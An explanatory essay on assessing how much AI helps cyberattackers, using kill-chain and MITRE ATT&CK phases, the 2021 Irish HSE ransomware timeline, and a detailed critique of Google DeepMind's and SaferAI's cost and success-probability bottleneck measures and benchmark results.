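# Using attack phases and bottlenecks to structure expert judgment of AI cyber risk

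## Attack phases and why experts are asked about them

Phase-based assessment is a way to estimate how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system would help people who break into computer networks. An assessor splits an intrusion into the steps an attacker must complete, asks security specialists how many resources each step takes or how often it fails, and then asks which steps the AI makes easier. Google DeepMind, an AI developer, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, both published versions of the method in 2025. The lists of steps are older and come from network defence. Two widely used lists are the cyber kill chain, a sequence of seven phases from the US defence company Lockheed Martin, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the research organisation MITRE maintains.

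Developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test what new models can do, and many of these tests produce a score on hacking exercises. The method is meant to help people judge what such a score means for a hospital or a bank that real criminals might attack.

### What a hacking score leaves open

Most such scores come from capture-the-flag tests (CTFs), puzzles that human hackers also solve in competitions. The solver receives something with a deliberate weakness, such as a small website or an encrypted message, and must exploit that weakness to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. A computer can mark the answer by checking the submitted text. *PACEbench* (2025), a test of hacking ability, places CTFs in the middle of a range that starts with quizzes about security knowledge and ends with simulated multi-step intrusions.

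*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now long out of date, solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges, including one of the twelve hard ones. A hospital's head of security can do very little with that score. Even a high score would not help much, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, because a defender who learns that a model is good at reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) still doesn't know what to buy or which emergency plan to rewrite.

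One limitation of CTF puzzles is that each usually tests a single skill, while a real attack combines many. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) acknowledges this but defends CTFs as a stand-in because good ones include real, published software flaws and a well-built series can imitate a whole attack. That is a fair defence of good CTFs, but it is less clear how widely it applies. According to *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), a 2025 benchmark called CVE-Bench found that performance was 3.5 to 6 times lower on real published flaws than on CTF puzzles. The benchmark tested 2025 models, so the size of that gap is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

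Even a perfect score on a cyber benchmark would not settle how much real-world risk a model poses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that practical constraints may keep attackers from using a capability often, and that some capabilities can do far more damage than others. A count of solved puzzles doesn't measure how often a capability would be used or how much damage it would do. The missing information is mostly about people: how many groups would try an attack, where they currently fail, and what they would consider worth the money. Researchers can compare how volunteers do on a task with and without a model, but they cannot run that experiment with a ransomware gang attacking a working hospital. So they ask people who have investigated break-ins or who are paid to simulate them.

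### Seven phases, followed through one attack

Three Lockheed Martin analysts, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, introduced the kill chain in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They had in mind well-funded espionage groups that return to the same target for years, but the phases also fit many crimes. One of the best documented is the 2021 attack on the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. The dates below come from *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned from the accounting firm PwC.

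*Reconnaissance* is the choice and study of a target. We can infer from the later email that the attackers had at least an HSE employee's address. Perhaps they had little else, since PwC remarks that a more sophisticated attack might have gathered intelligence in advance. *Weaponization* means packing malicious code into something the attacker can send, here a Microsoft Excel file. *Delivery* was an email sent on 16 March 2021 with the file attached. *Exploitation*, when the intruder's code runs, came two days later, when the employee opened the file. Hutchins and colleagues count both fooling a user and breaking software as exploitation.

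*Installation* gives the intruder a lasting presence. On 23 March the attackers made sure their access would survive a restart of the machine. *Command and control* is the channel through which an intruder directs an infected computer from outside. The attackers must have had one, since they kept operating in the network for eight weeks. On 31 March the HSE's antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware groups commonly use, but it was set only to monitor and did not block them.

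*Actions on objectives* covers whatever the intruder came to do. After five quiet weeks, the attackers first reached the HSE's servers on 7 May, using accounts with extensive privileges, and by 12 May they were inside seven hospitals. They went through folders and took data. At about one in the morning on 14 May, they set off ransomware, software that encrypts files so the owner cannot read them without a key.

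The HSE switched off all its systems. That morning 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services, and radiotherapy stopped at five centres. The Irish state auditor's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) reports a ransom demand of almost $20 million, which the HSE did not pay. It puts the HSE's costs for 2021 at €37 million in running expenses and €14 million in capital spending, excluding staff time and the costs of the independently run hospitals. The attackers posted a working decryption tool within a week, but recovery took until late September.

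Hutchins and colleagues concluded from their model that, because the attacker must succeed at every phase, a single effective countermeasure stops the attack. The Irish case partly supports this. The same attackers also got into the networks of the Department of Health and of Beaumont Hospital in Dublin, where staff acted on monitoring alerts in time to prevent widespread encryption. The HSE had warnings too, but when its staff investigated suspicious traffic reported by a hospital on 13 May, they wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source. The chance of getting through a phase therefore depends on the victim as well as the attacker, and questions to experts have to specify both. An attacker who is stopped can also try again, as Hutchins and colleagues expected the groups they studied to do.

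The dates show why a record of events can't replace judgment. Fifty days passed between the first infection and the first compromised server, but only seven between that server and the encryption. The long wait could equally mean that spreading through the network was hard or that the gang was busy with other victims. An AI system that speeds up the technical work would make a large difference in the first case and almost none in the second, and the timeline alone doesn't show which case applies.

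### ATT&CK: aims and methods without a fixed order

More than half of what happened in Ireland falls into the kill chain's last phase, which makes the model a coarse way to identify where AI helps. *Adversary Models*, a set of university course notes, lists other weaknesses. The chain is linear, so it poorly fits attackers who return to earlier phases or do several things at once. It also leaves out insiders and does not describe how attackers carry out each phase.

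ATT&CK divides attacks more finely. A *tactic* is an attacker's immediate aim, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the "why" of an action, and a *technique* is a way of achieving that aim. For example, obtaining passwords is a tactic (Credential Access), and copying them from a computer's memory is a technique for doing so. Because attackers change their immediate aims as they go, tactics have no set order, and an intrusion can skip some and repeat others. The events in the table below come from PwC, and the labels are an interpretation.

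| Date in 2021 | Event | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–18 March | Employee receives and opens the file | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access, Execution |
| 23 March | Attackers secure access that survives a restart | Installation | Persistence |
| 7 May | They add more lasting malware to the same machine | Installation, a second time | Persistence, a second time |
| 7 May | They survey the network from inside | Actions on objectives | Discovery |
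| 7–12 May | They enter servers and hospitals | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
| 12–13 May | They browse folders and bundle files | Actions on objectives | Discovery, Collection |
| 14 May | They encrypt systems | Actions on objectives | Impact |

The catalogue keeps changing. It opened to the public in 2015 with 9 tactics and 96 techniques. Version 20 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Phones and industrial equipment have separate lists. Version 19 added the fifteenth tactic by splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). SaferAI's risk models date from December 2025 and use 14 tactics, so anyone comparing their results with the current list has to merge those two back into one.

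MITRE acknowledges that ATT&CK has limits as a description of how attacks happen. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, explain that the entries come largely from public reports, although victims and investigators never publish the vast majority of the incidents they discover. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* names five biases in those reports, including writers' preference for the novel over the routine and the large share of material that comes from a few security firms. MITRE warns that using the reports to estimate how common a technique is may give a misleading answer. The entries also don't include a technique's cost or failure rate, so an assessor of AI risk has to get those numbers, the ones they most want, from somewhere else.

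The catalogue also lags behind events. Until 2019 it had no tactic for destroying or disabling systems, so the final step of the Irish attack would have had no proper place in it. Version 20 includes techniques that rely on AI and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, but only because someone had already seen or demonstrated them. An expert who works down the list will think carefully about how AI changes familiar methods, but is more likely to miss a method that nobody has used yet.

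### Baseline, uplift and elicitation

Any claim that AI makes attacks worse needs a *baseline*, which is the estimate for an attack in which AI gives no useful help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI study, bases this estimate on threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. The baseline gets harder to observe every year as more attackers use AI. Rodriguez and colleagues had already examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks by early 2025. As the practice spreads, an attack without AI becomes a hypothetical case instead of an ordinary crime.

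*Uplift* is the change in an attacker's costs, success, volume or reach that comes from using AI. Murray and colleagues distinguish three types: efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to take on bigger and better-defended victims). A gang that uses AI to send ten times as many phishing emails, each no more convincing than before, has volume uplift but no efficacy uplift. Two experts who agree about that gang can still give different answers when asked "how much uplift?", because one may be estimating volume and the other efficacy.

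*Expert elicitation* is a planned procedure for asking experts for estimates and how unsure they are of them. Every expert gets the same question, background information and answer format, usually a best guess with a range around it. In a *Delphi study*, experts answer in rounds, seeing the others' estimates and reasons between rounds, and may then revise their own. A *direct estimate* is an expert's answer to the overall question with no prescribed breakdown. *Decomposition* instead splits the question into smaller ones and combines the answers by a stated rule.

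### One question, asked both ways

Suppose an assessor wants to know how a new model would affect ransomware attacks on public hospitals. The assessor could ask an expert directly, "If criminals had this model for a year, by what factor would the expected damage change?" The expert might answer that the damage would double, with a range from no change to a fivefold increase.

In the phase-by-phase version, the expert considers one type of gang attacking one type of hospital, and starts with the baseline, where the gang doesn't have the model. In how many of 100 attempts does an employee open the file? In what share of those do the attackers keep their foothold? Of the attempts that get that far, in what share do they reach the servers, and in what share of those do they encrypt the servers before anyone steps in? Suppose the answers are 30 attempts, then a half, two-fifths and a half (all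 invented numbers). Multiplying them gives 3 successes per 100 attempts. The expert then answers the same questions assuming the attackers have the model, and changes only the first answer, from 30 to 45, because the emails would read better. This gives 4.5 successes per 100 attempts, 1.5 times the baseline.

There are now two answers, and the gap between them is something to discuss. Perhaps the expert who said "double" also expected more gangs to enter the business, which none of the four questions covered, or "double" may just have been a round number. The direct answer alone can't show which, though it does leave room for considerations that the list of phases omits. Murray and colleagues cover the first possibility by multiplying the chance of success by three further quantities, or *risk factors*: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, and the damage from each success.

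An assessor who takes the second route has to choose what to ask about each phase. Google DeepMind surveyed experts on the relative cost of each phase, and SaferAI's models use each phase's chance of success.

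## Three meanings of "bottleneck"

Phase-based studies look for the *bottleneck*, the phase that holds attackers back, because AI that eases this phase should matter most. But the word covers several different problems. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a bottleneck as a phase with "significant hurdles" for the attacker. Before they surveyed anyone, they listed such hurdles using records from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. Their list includes three kinds of hurdle. Keeping up a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it stops responding, takes a lot of resources. Malware may fail because security software detects it. Finding a software flaw that nobody else knows about takes deep expertise.

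Each meaning of "bottleneck" has its own measure. A phase's *resource share* is the fraction of the attacker's total resources spent on it. Its *chance of failure* is how often attackers who reach it get no further. A *missing capability* is a skill that the attack requires but few attackers have. Assessors who use different measures can pick different phases of the same attack as the bottleneck, so a claim that AI "removes the bottleneck" means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

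### Putting a price on each phase

Google DeepMind's survey borrowed two ideas from *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020): splitting an attack into phases and asking for cost ranges. Earlier researchers had rated phases by their assumed difficulty or duration. Haga and colleagues, who studied the security of merchant ships, rated them by monetary cost. They had to estimate these costs because new technology has almost no history of attacks to learn from.

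For each of the seven kill chain phases, an analyst lists the resources an attacker must have. These can be skills, physical objects, software, small items such as a password, or actions such as bribing someone. The analyst then lists the ways to get each resource. The attacker needs every resource but only one way of getting each. Every option has a cost range and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The minimum cost of the attack is the sum of the cheapest options across all phases, and the maximum is the sum of the most expensive ones.

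The worked example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart display that falsifies the ship's position and could cause a collision. Other researchers had demonstrated such an attack together with the Royal Norwegian Navy but gave no costs, so Haga and colleagues estimated them. For example, an attacker needs a working display to study, and can buy the hardware for $10,000 to $30,000 or run a much cheaper software simulation. Delivery costs almost nothing when an email is enough, but here it was expensive because the display has no connection to outside networks. Someone has to get onto the ship's bridge or bribe an insider. AI would probably do little to lower that cost. Connecting the display to the internet for chart updates would lower it a great deal, and Haga and colleagues warn that a shipowner who does so will need other protection.

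Eight security professionals tried an early version of the tool. Seven had trouble telling a resource from a way of getting it, though this improved with practice, and all eight agreed that laying out the resources would raise awareness of the threat. The test is decent evidence that people can use the method, but it provides no evidence that the prices are right because it did not compare them with what any real attacker had paid.

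Another problem is that the confidence scores depend on how finely the analyst divides the resources. The tool averages the scores of the options for each resource, then multiplies the averages together. Ten resources with a score of 0.8 each give the whole attack a score of about 0.11. Haga and colleagues consider this natural, since having to acquire more things adds uncertainty. But an analyst who splits one resource into two, both as well supported as the original, lowers its contribution from 0.8 to 0.64 without having learned anything. Haga and colleagues recommend the method for specific attacks with few options, and in their workshop slides they describe it as work in progress.

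Cost ranges also make cost shares less certain than they look. If a phase costs between $10,000 and $30,000 and the rest of the attack costs between $30,000 and $50,000, the phase's share could be anything from 17% ($10,000 of $60,000) to 50% ($30,000 of $60,000).

### How much a cheaper phase saves

Cost shares are useful because they put a limit on how much AI can save an attacker by helping with one phase. Set the total cost of the attack at 1, and let *s* be the share that goes into the phase. If AI makes the phase *k* times cheaper, the rest of the attack still costs 1 − *s*, and the phase now costs *s*/*k*:

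new total cost = 1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

Rodriguez and colleagues report that weaponization accounts for about 36% of an attack's cost on average. At that share, if AI halves the cost of the phase, the whole attack costs 82% of what it did before. If AI makes the phase ten times cheaper, the attack costs 67.6% of the original, and if the phase becomes free, the attack still costs 64%, which makes it only about 1.56 times cheaper. Making the phase ten times cheaper therefore achieves 90% of the possible saving, so even an AI that is a thousand times better at the phase can add very little.

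Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer speed in 1967. If a program spends a third of its time on one task, speeding up that task alone can make the program at most 1.5 times as fast. To make an attack ten times cheaper, AI has to remove 90% of its total cost, which almost always means helping with several phases.

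Each phase's share of the total cost changes as AI improves. After the tenfold saving above, the phase that took 36% of the cost takes only about 5%. Another phase rises from 20% to 30%, although it costs as much as before. To estimate where the next model will save attackers money, analysts therefore have to recalculate the shares with current AI included. *k* should also reflect the net saving, after accounting for the price of the AI and the hours spent checking its work.

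A defender who wants to make an attack more expensive faces no such limit. If a phase takes 5% of the cost and a new security measure makes it 100 times as expensive, the whole attack costs almost six times as much. This is the idea behind Haga's master's thesis (2020), from which the joint paper grew: an attacker who cannot get one necessary resource cannot carry out the attack, however cheap everything else is. But the defender has to block every way of getting that resource. Raising the price of the ship's display hardware achieves nothing while the software simulation is still on sale.

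### Where attacks fail

SaferAI's researchers mostly use "bottleneck" in a different sense. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an early pilot for their risk models, gives the example of a step that is very unlikely to succeed without a language model. This meaning doesn't depend on what the step costs.

The measure starts from the same kind of chances as the hospital example: *p*(*t*) is the chance of success at phase *t* for attackers who have got through all the earlier phases. Because these chances multiply, it is hard to say how much of the difficulty comes from each phase, so SaferAI takes logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. The quantity −log *p*(*t*) is called *surprisal*. It is zero for a phase that always works and grows as success becomes rarer. Dividing each phase's surprisal by the total for all phases gives its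 *normalised surprisal*:

share of phase *t* = −log *p*(*t*) ÷ sum of −log *p* over all phases

The shares add up to 100%, and the base of the logarithm makes no difference to them.

A hypothetical attack has three phases, with success chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25. The whole attack succeeds about 11% of the time. The table shows what happens if AI raises the third phase's chance to 0.9 and changes nothing else.

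| Phase | Chance before | Share of surprisal before | Chance after | Share of surprisal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phase | 0.9 | 5% | 0.9 | 12% |
| Middle phase | 0.5 | 32% | 0.5 | 77% |
| Final phase | 0.25 | 63% | 0.9 | 12% |
| Whole attack | 0.11 | | 0.41 | |

The bottleneck has moved to the middle phase, just as bottlenecks move in SaferAI's ransomware model when attackers get better AI. Attackers get through the middle phase exactly as often as before, so the rise in its share from 32% to 77% doesn't mean it has become harder. They now succeed almost four times as often overall, and the middle phase accounts for most of the failures that remain.

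The shares also don't show how hard the attack is overall. In the example, perfecting the final phase would make attacks succeed four times as often, because that phase's chance of success would rise from 25% to 100%. But if an attack already succeeded 90% of the time, and one phase had the same 63% share of a much smaller total surprisal, perfecting that phase would raise the success rate only to about 96%. A table of normalised surprisal should therefore include the overall chance of success.

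A phase's share of the total cost limits how much help with that phase can save, but the same help can raise the chance of success many times over. If attackers get through a phase once in 100 attempts and AI makes it reliable, they succeed 100 times as often. So for the same improvement, an assessor who thinks about cost will expect a modest effect, while one who thinks about failure will expect a huge one. Both can be right because they are predicting different outcomes, the attack's cost and its chance of success.

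### A skill that few attackers have

Costs and chances describe an attacker who can at least try. Some attacks are simply out of reach for most groups because they lack a particular skill. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, use "bottleneck" in this sense when they argue that the ability to write an unusually powerful kind of exploit is what most would-be makers of destructive worms lack. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a worm is malware that spreads by itself.)

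A skill is a missing capability only if the attack can't be done without it and few groups have it. Finding unknown software flaws is a rare skill, but it isn't a missing capability for a ransomware gang that can get in by fooling an employee, because the gang doesn't need it. The natural measure is the number of groups that have the skill, and an average chance of success is a poor substitute.

To see why, imagine 100 groups that each attempt an attack once a year. In one case, every group has a 1% chance of getting through the hardest phase. In another, one skilled group always gets through and the other 99 never do. Both cases average one success a year and a 1% chance per group. Now suppose AI doubles each group's chance, up to a maximum of 100%. Successes double in the first case but don't change in the second, because the skilled group already succeeds every time and doubling a zero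 chance leaves it at zero. But if AI enabled ten more groups to do what the skilled group does, successes in the second case would rise from one a year to eleven. An assessor therefore needs experts to estimate how the chance varies between groups, as well as its average.

Surprisal breaks down in this situation anyway, because −log *p* is infinite for a group with no chance at some phase, and the formula for the shares then gives no answer. Cost models run into a similar difficulty. Haga and colleagues first tried to predict who would carry out an attack by comparing its price with what different kinds of attackers could afford, but found this not very useful. They added rules, including one that excludes any attacker who lacks the technical skill for some part of the attack, however cheap that part is.

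### Three answers for one attack

The next table describes an invented attack on a factory. The costs and chances are for a group that has all the necessary skills.

| Phase | Share of cost | Chance of success | Share of surprisal | Groups with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malware | 60% | 100% | 0% | Nearly all |
| Getting an employee to open an email | 5% | 10% | 74% | Nearly all |
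| Reaching the control system | 15% | 50% | 22% | About half |
| Disrupting the machinery | 20% | 90% | 3% | 1 in 50 |

An assessor who defines the bottleneck as the most expensive step would choose the malware. One who defines it as the step most likely to fail would choose the email, and one who defines it as the step most groups can't carry out would choose the machinery, which takes an engineer's knowledge of the plant. If AI made the malware free, the cost of the attack would fall by a factor of 2.5. If every employee opened the email, successes would rise from 4.5 to 45 in every 100 attempts. If AI taught everyone how the machinery works, the share of groups able to carry out the attack could rise from 1 in 50 to about half. These effects have no common unit, so ranking them takes further estimates, such as how many more attacks a group would launch if each one cost less.

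A phase that usually fails is a weak obstacle if attackers can easily try again. Suppose they email 20 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of opening the email, and nobody raises the alarm. The chance that at least one opens it is about 88%. The email's share of the surprisal then drops from 74% to 14%, and reaching the control system becomes the bottleneck with 75%. This change comes entirely from counting whole campaigns instead of single emails, and involves no AI. Anyone who asks experts about the email phase therefore has to specify whether they mean a single email or a whole campaign. They also have to specify the consequences of a failure, because a failed email usually sets the attacker back much less than an alarm inside the factory's network.

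Preparing the malware is the opposite case, a phase that takes a lot of resources but never fails. Its surprisal is zero, so a study of failures alone would leave it out, even though a group that needed fewer resources for malware might attack twice as often. Murray and colleagues count such effects elsewhere in their models. They sometimes set the success of Reconnaissance and Resource Development (the ATT&CK tactic of acquiring tools and accounts) at 100%, reasoning that an attack cannot start until both are complete. In the model, a group that fails at them makes fewer attempts per year, and a group that does them badly has a lower chance of success in later phases. They sometimes set Defense Evasion at 100% too, because the chances for other tactics already include avoiding detection. A surprisal of zero in these models can therefore mean either that a phase is easy or that its difficulty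 is counted elsewhere.

### What attackers can buy, and what they can't

Attackers don't have to do every phase themselves. In one of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues model, they buy stolen login details, and Haga and colleagues note that criminals can hire others to do the work. A market changes the baseline for measuring how much AI saves. Suppose the factory attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to write the malware, and AI cuts the $60,000 to $6,000. AI then reduces the total cost by 54%. If somebody already sells equally good malware for $10,000, however, AI reduces the total only from $50,000 to $46,000, a saving of 8%. In that case, disrupting the machinery, at $20,000, was already the most expensive phase before AI. Unless the question asks for the cheapest way to get the malware, an expert may estimate the cost of writing it from scratch and overstate what AI changes.

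Attackers can also buy a capability they lack, if someone will sell it. If only a few engineers understand the factory's machinery and none will work for criminals, money doesn't help. AI would make the largest difference in that case, because it would provide a capability that nobody will sell to the attackers.

Buying from criminals requires trust, because the buyer can't take a seller to court over malware that doesn't work, and the seller might be an undercover police officer. Members of a gang that splits the work also have to trust each other to keep quiet and share the money. None of the four rows in the factory table covers trust. Even if AI made every phase easier, a group might never attack because its members don't trust each other enough to start. AI could also reduce the need for trust, if one person with a good model could do the work of four. An expert who goes through the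 phases one at a time would probably not mention either possibility unless asked.

Other limits are outside the phases too. Haga and colleagues exclude attackers who are unwilling to spend the time or break the law, or who lack inside access. Halstead and Righetti estimate attackers' willingness to release a worm separately from their ability to build one.

The shortage of skilled people is harder to place because it affects almost every phase. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most of the kill chain used to need skilled human operators, and that AI that can replace them could lead to far more attacks. Amdahl's law shows why a phase-by-phase assessment can miss this. If an attack has seven phases that cost the same, making one of them ten times cheaper with AI makes the attack only about 1.15 times cheaper, while doing so for all seven makes it ten times cheaper.

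## Google DeepMind's survey of what each phase costs

The cost shares in the factory example were invented. To get real ones, Rodriguez and colleagues asked Google employees who break into computer systems for a living what it would take to repeat 13 known attacks.

Google DeepMind's survey supports the second stage of a four-stage plan: collect typical attacks, find the phases that hold attackers back, test how much an AI model helps with those phases, and combine the results into one score for the model. The survey may stay useful longer than the other parts of the plan because the experts estimated the cost of attacks carried out without AI, so their answers don't depend on which model is current.

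### From 12,000 records to seven attack types

The plan starts from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Most of the published examples are mundane. People asked about publicly known software flaws, or wanted help with a script or a profile for a fake company. Others wanted more persuasive emails for business fraud, or a way to find the sensitive documents in a large collection.

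Such records show where attackers ask AI for help, which may not be where they need it most. Asking about a published flaw takes a minute, so people will do it often even if it saves them little. The catalogue also depends on what Google can see. Rodriguez and colleagues say one source is an analysis of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini. If most of the 12,000 records come from there, they reveal little about attackers who use another company's model or run one on their own machines.

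The researchers chose seven attack types from these records, Mandiant's investigations and a public database of major incidents. The types include phishing, malware, denial-of-service attacks, man-in-the-middle attacks (secretly intercepting traffic between two parties), SQL injection (slipping database commands into a website's input fields) and zero-day attacks (exploiting flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about).

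The researchers call this set a "basket", after the basket of goods used to measure inflation. Statisticians price the same items, such as bread, rent and bus tickets, every month and report how the total changes. An assessor could likewise re-estimate the cost of the same attacks for each new AI model and see how much it had fallen.

The analogy with an inflation index is imperfect. A statistics office fills its basket according to what households spend money on, while Rodriguez and colleagues chose attack types that are common and severe and that AI seemed likely to help with. Their choice is sensible if the aim is to find trouble early, but an average over their basket will probably overstate how much AI lowers the cost of cyberattacks in general.

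The other problem is that the types overlap. Phishing is a way of getting in, malware is a tool, and a zero-day is a kind of flaw, so a single intrusion can involve all three. The 2024 attack on the US mortgage lender LoanDepot appears as an example of phishing, although it was a ransomware attack and ransomware belongs under malware. Anyone weighting the types by how common they are would first have to decide where such cases go.

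The researchers listed hurdles with the help of Mandiant's records, and the paper's appendix groups them by attack type. For phishing, the hurdles are gathering information about the target, making the malicious file or link, and delivering it, which together make up most of a phishing attack. The lists for the six types named above contain 27 hurdles in total, none of them quantified. A security team could use the lists as a checklist but could not tell which hurdle matters most. To determine that, the researchers needed estimates of each hurdle's size.

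### Thirteen attacks, ten experts

The 13 attacks in the survey all date from 2010 or later. Ten of Google's offensive security experts each went through two attacks by kill chain phase. For each phase, they estimated what it would take the median Google expert to replicate that part of the attack without AI.

Experts were asked to estimate the minimum human-days and direct expenses that a sophisticated adversary would have to spend. They gave both as intervals and rated their confidence. The estimates then went through peer review. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year so that they could add them to the expenses. They counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

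Suppose an expert thinks a phase would take 20 to 40 days of work and $5,000 to $15,000 in expenses (invented numbers). If a year of labour costs $500,000 and has 250 working days, each day costs $2,000. At the midpoints of both ranges, the phase costs $60,000 in labour and $10,000 in expenses. That is 17.5% of the cost of a $400,000 attack, and the phase is a bottleneck.

Much of this design is good. People who simulate attacks professionally plan their own projects, so they should be better at estimating how many days a phase takes than what it is worth on the market. Specifying who does the work also helps, because the time needed depends on that. And all the experts were estimating the work behind something that really happened, so two of them were less likely to imagine different attacks.

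The experts were told to estimate the minimum needed for a replication, and they knew which approach had worked, so their estimates leave out failed attempts. The original attackers may have spent months on approaches that didn't work, and that effort may not have been spread evenly across the phases. Searching for an unknown flaw probably involves far more wasted work than sending an email.

The 10% threshold is also low. If all seven phases of an attack cost the same, each would make up about 14% of the total and count as a bottleneck. A phase that makes up 11% of the cost also gets the same "bottleneck" label as one that makes up 80%.

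### Weaponization took the largest share

Weaponization was the most expensive phase on average, and reconnaissance also took a substantial share.

| Phase | Times it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% |
| The other five phases combined | 18 | about 45% |

The three rows add up to 34 bottlenecks in 13 attacks, or about 2.6 per attack. Even by this generous definition, a typical attack had two or three expensive phases and four or five cheap ones. Rodriguez and colleagues give an average cost of $206,700 for weaponization and $44,800 for reconnaissance. If nearly all of that were labour at $2,000 a day, it would be about 103 days of work for weaponization and 22 for reconnaissance.

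The average percentages and average dollar figures don't seem to cover the same attacks. The percentages are probably averages over all 13 attacks, because they add up to about 100%, as the seven phases' shares do within a single attack. If each average covered only the attacks in which that phase was a bottleneck, the small shares would have dropped out and the total would normally be higher. The dollar figures look like averages over only those attacks in which the phase was a bottleneck. Both readings are inferences from the numbers, but a reader who assumes that the percentages and dollars describe the same attacks could easily misinterpret them.

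If the percentages do cover all 13 attacks, weaponization's average share of 35.94% means that its shares of resources sum to about 467 percentage points. Its share was below 10% in each of the four attacks where it was not a bottleneck, so those four contributed less than 40 points altogether. In the other nine, it must have averaged between 47% and 52%, so the overall average of 36% may not describe any single attack. The same calculation gives an average of between 27% and 36% for reconnaissance in the seven attacks where it was a bottleneck.

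This spread also suggests that two decimal places are too precise. If the 13 attacks were a random sample of a larger group, the standard error of the weaponization average (a measure of how far it might be off by chance) would be at least five percentage points. They weren't a random sample, and the experts' own uncertainty adds to the possible error. "Between a quarter and a half" would be a fairer summary of the finding.

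The dollar averages are even more fragile because of SolarWinds. In that operation, discovered in 2020, intruders hid their code in updates to a widely used network-management program, reaching thousands of organisations. If the dollar figures do cover only bottlenecks, then a single phase of the SolarWinds attack must have cost about $2.56 million. That is more than five years of a Google expert's time and about 12 times the average for weaponization. This one estimate is enough to reverse the ranking of the phases by dollars. Shares are the better figures to quote because they count every attack equally, so one enormous attack distorts them less. A reader interested in the total resources that attackers spend would still want dollar averages, but 13 cases are too few to produce reliable ones.

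Another weakness is how the estimates were spread across attacks. Ten experts with two attacks each make 20 estimates. If every attack received one or two, as seems likely, then seven attacks had a second opinion and six had none, so nobody can tell how far another expert would have disagreed on those six. All ten experts also had the same employer, so they may share assumptions about which tools are available and how long things take, and a second Google expert would not necessarily notice them.

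### Google's prices and a criminal's

A salary of $500,000 is plausible for a senior security engineer at Google, and far more than most criminals could earn in a year of legal work. But if labour were the only cost and the same kind of person did every phase, the salary would not affect each phase's share of the total. Weaponization would take 36% of the resources whether a day of work cost $2,000 or $20.

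The salary matters once the attacker has to buy things. Suppose one phase takes 50 days of work and another requires $100,000 of equipment. At Google's rates, they cost the same. For a group whose members work for a tenth as much, the labour costs $10,000 and the equipment still costs $100,000, which is 91% of the total. Assuming a high salary therefore tends to place the bottlenecks in phases that take a lot of work, which are also the phases where AI looks most useful. An assessor could check for this by recalculating the shares at several salaries, since the experts gave days and expenses separately.

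Because the survey assumes that the median Google expert does the work, it expresses the need for rare skills as time. If a task takes that expert three weeks, the survey records three weeks, even if most ransomware gangs could not do the task at all. The survey's figure for weaponization also fits a group that builds its own tools, as a state-backed group might, much better than a gang that buys them.

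The choice of cases also limits what the survey can show. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes what appears to be the same survey or a closely related one, covering the ten or more highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. They include ransomware, data theft, state espionage, worms and attacks on critical infrastructure. These cases are a reasonable choice for a company that wants to know whether its model could contribute to a disaster, but all of them are attacks that succeeded. Most intrusions probably fail at an early phase and at little cost, so they would not appear on such a list. The survey can therefore be used to estimate how much a successful attack costs, but not how many attempts fail or at which phase.

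### From the price of a phase to the effect of AI

The ten experts estimated the cost of attacks without AI, but were not asked how much AI would change that cost. Rodriguez and colleagues inferred that change from a list of possibilities and a set of tests.

Nearly every hurdle in the appendix is listed with a suggestion for how AI could help attackers overcome it. For zero-day attacks, AI could search large amounts of code for unknown flaws much faster than people can. For phishing, it could collect information about victims and write messages to suit them. None of the suggestions includes an estimate of how many days AI would save. The list is useful for thinking up tests, but it is weak evidence that AI reduces the cost of a phase, because it adds very little to what readers could imagine themselves.

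Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 CTF challenges built by an outside company, allowing it up to 30 commands for each. The model solved 11: both of the trivial challenges, which only checked that it could follow instructions, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and one hard one. The researchers' conclusions from these results are still relevant, although the model is now outdated.

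An earlier version of the paper reports 12 solved challenges, with six easy ones and no hard ones. However, its table of solved challenges lists four easy, four medium and one hard, which together with the two trivial ones makes 11, the number in the final version. The corrected count means the model solved one hard challenge rather than none.

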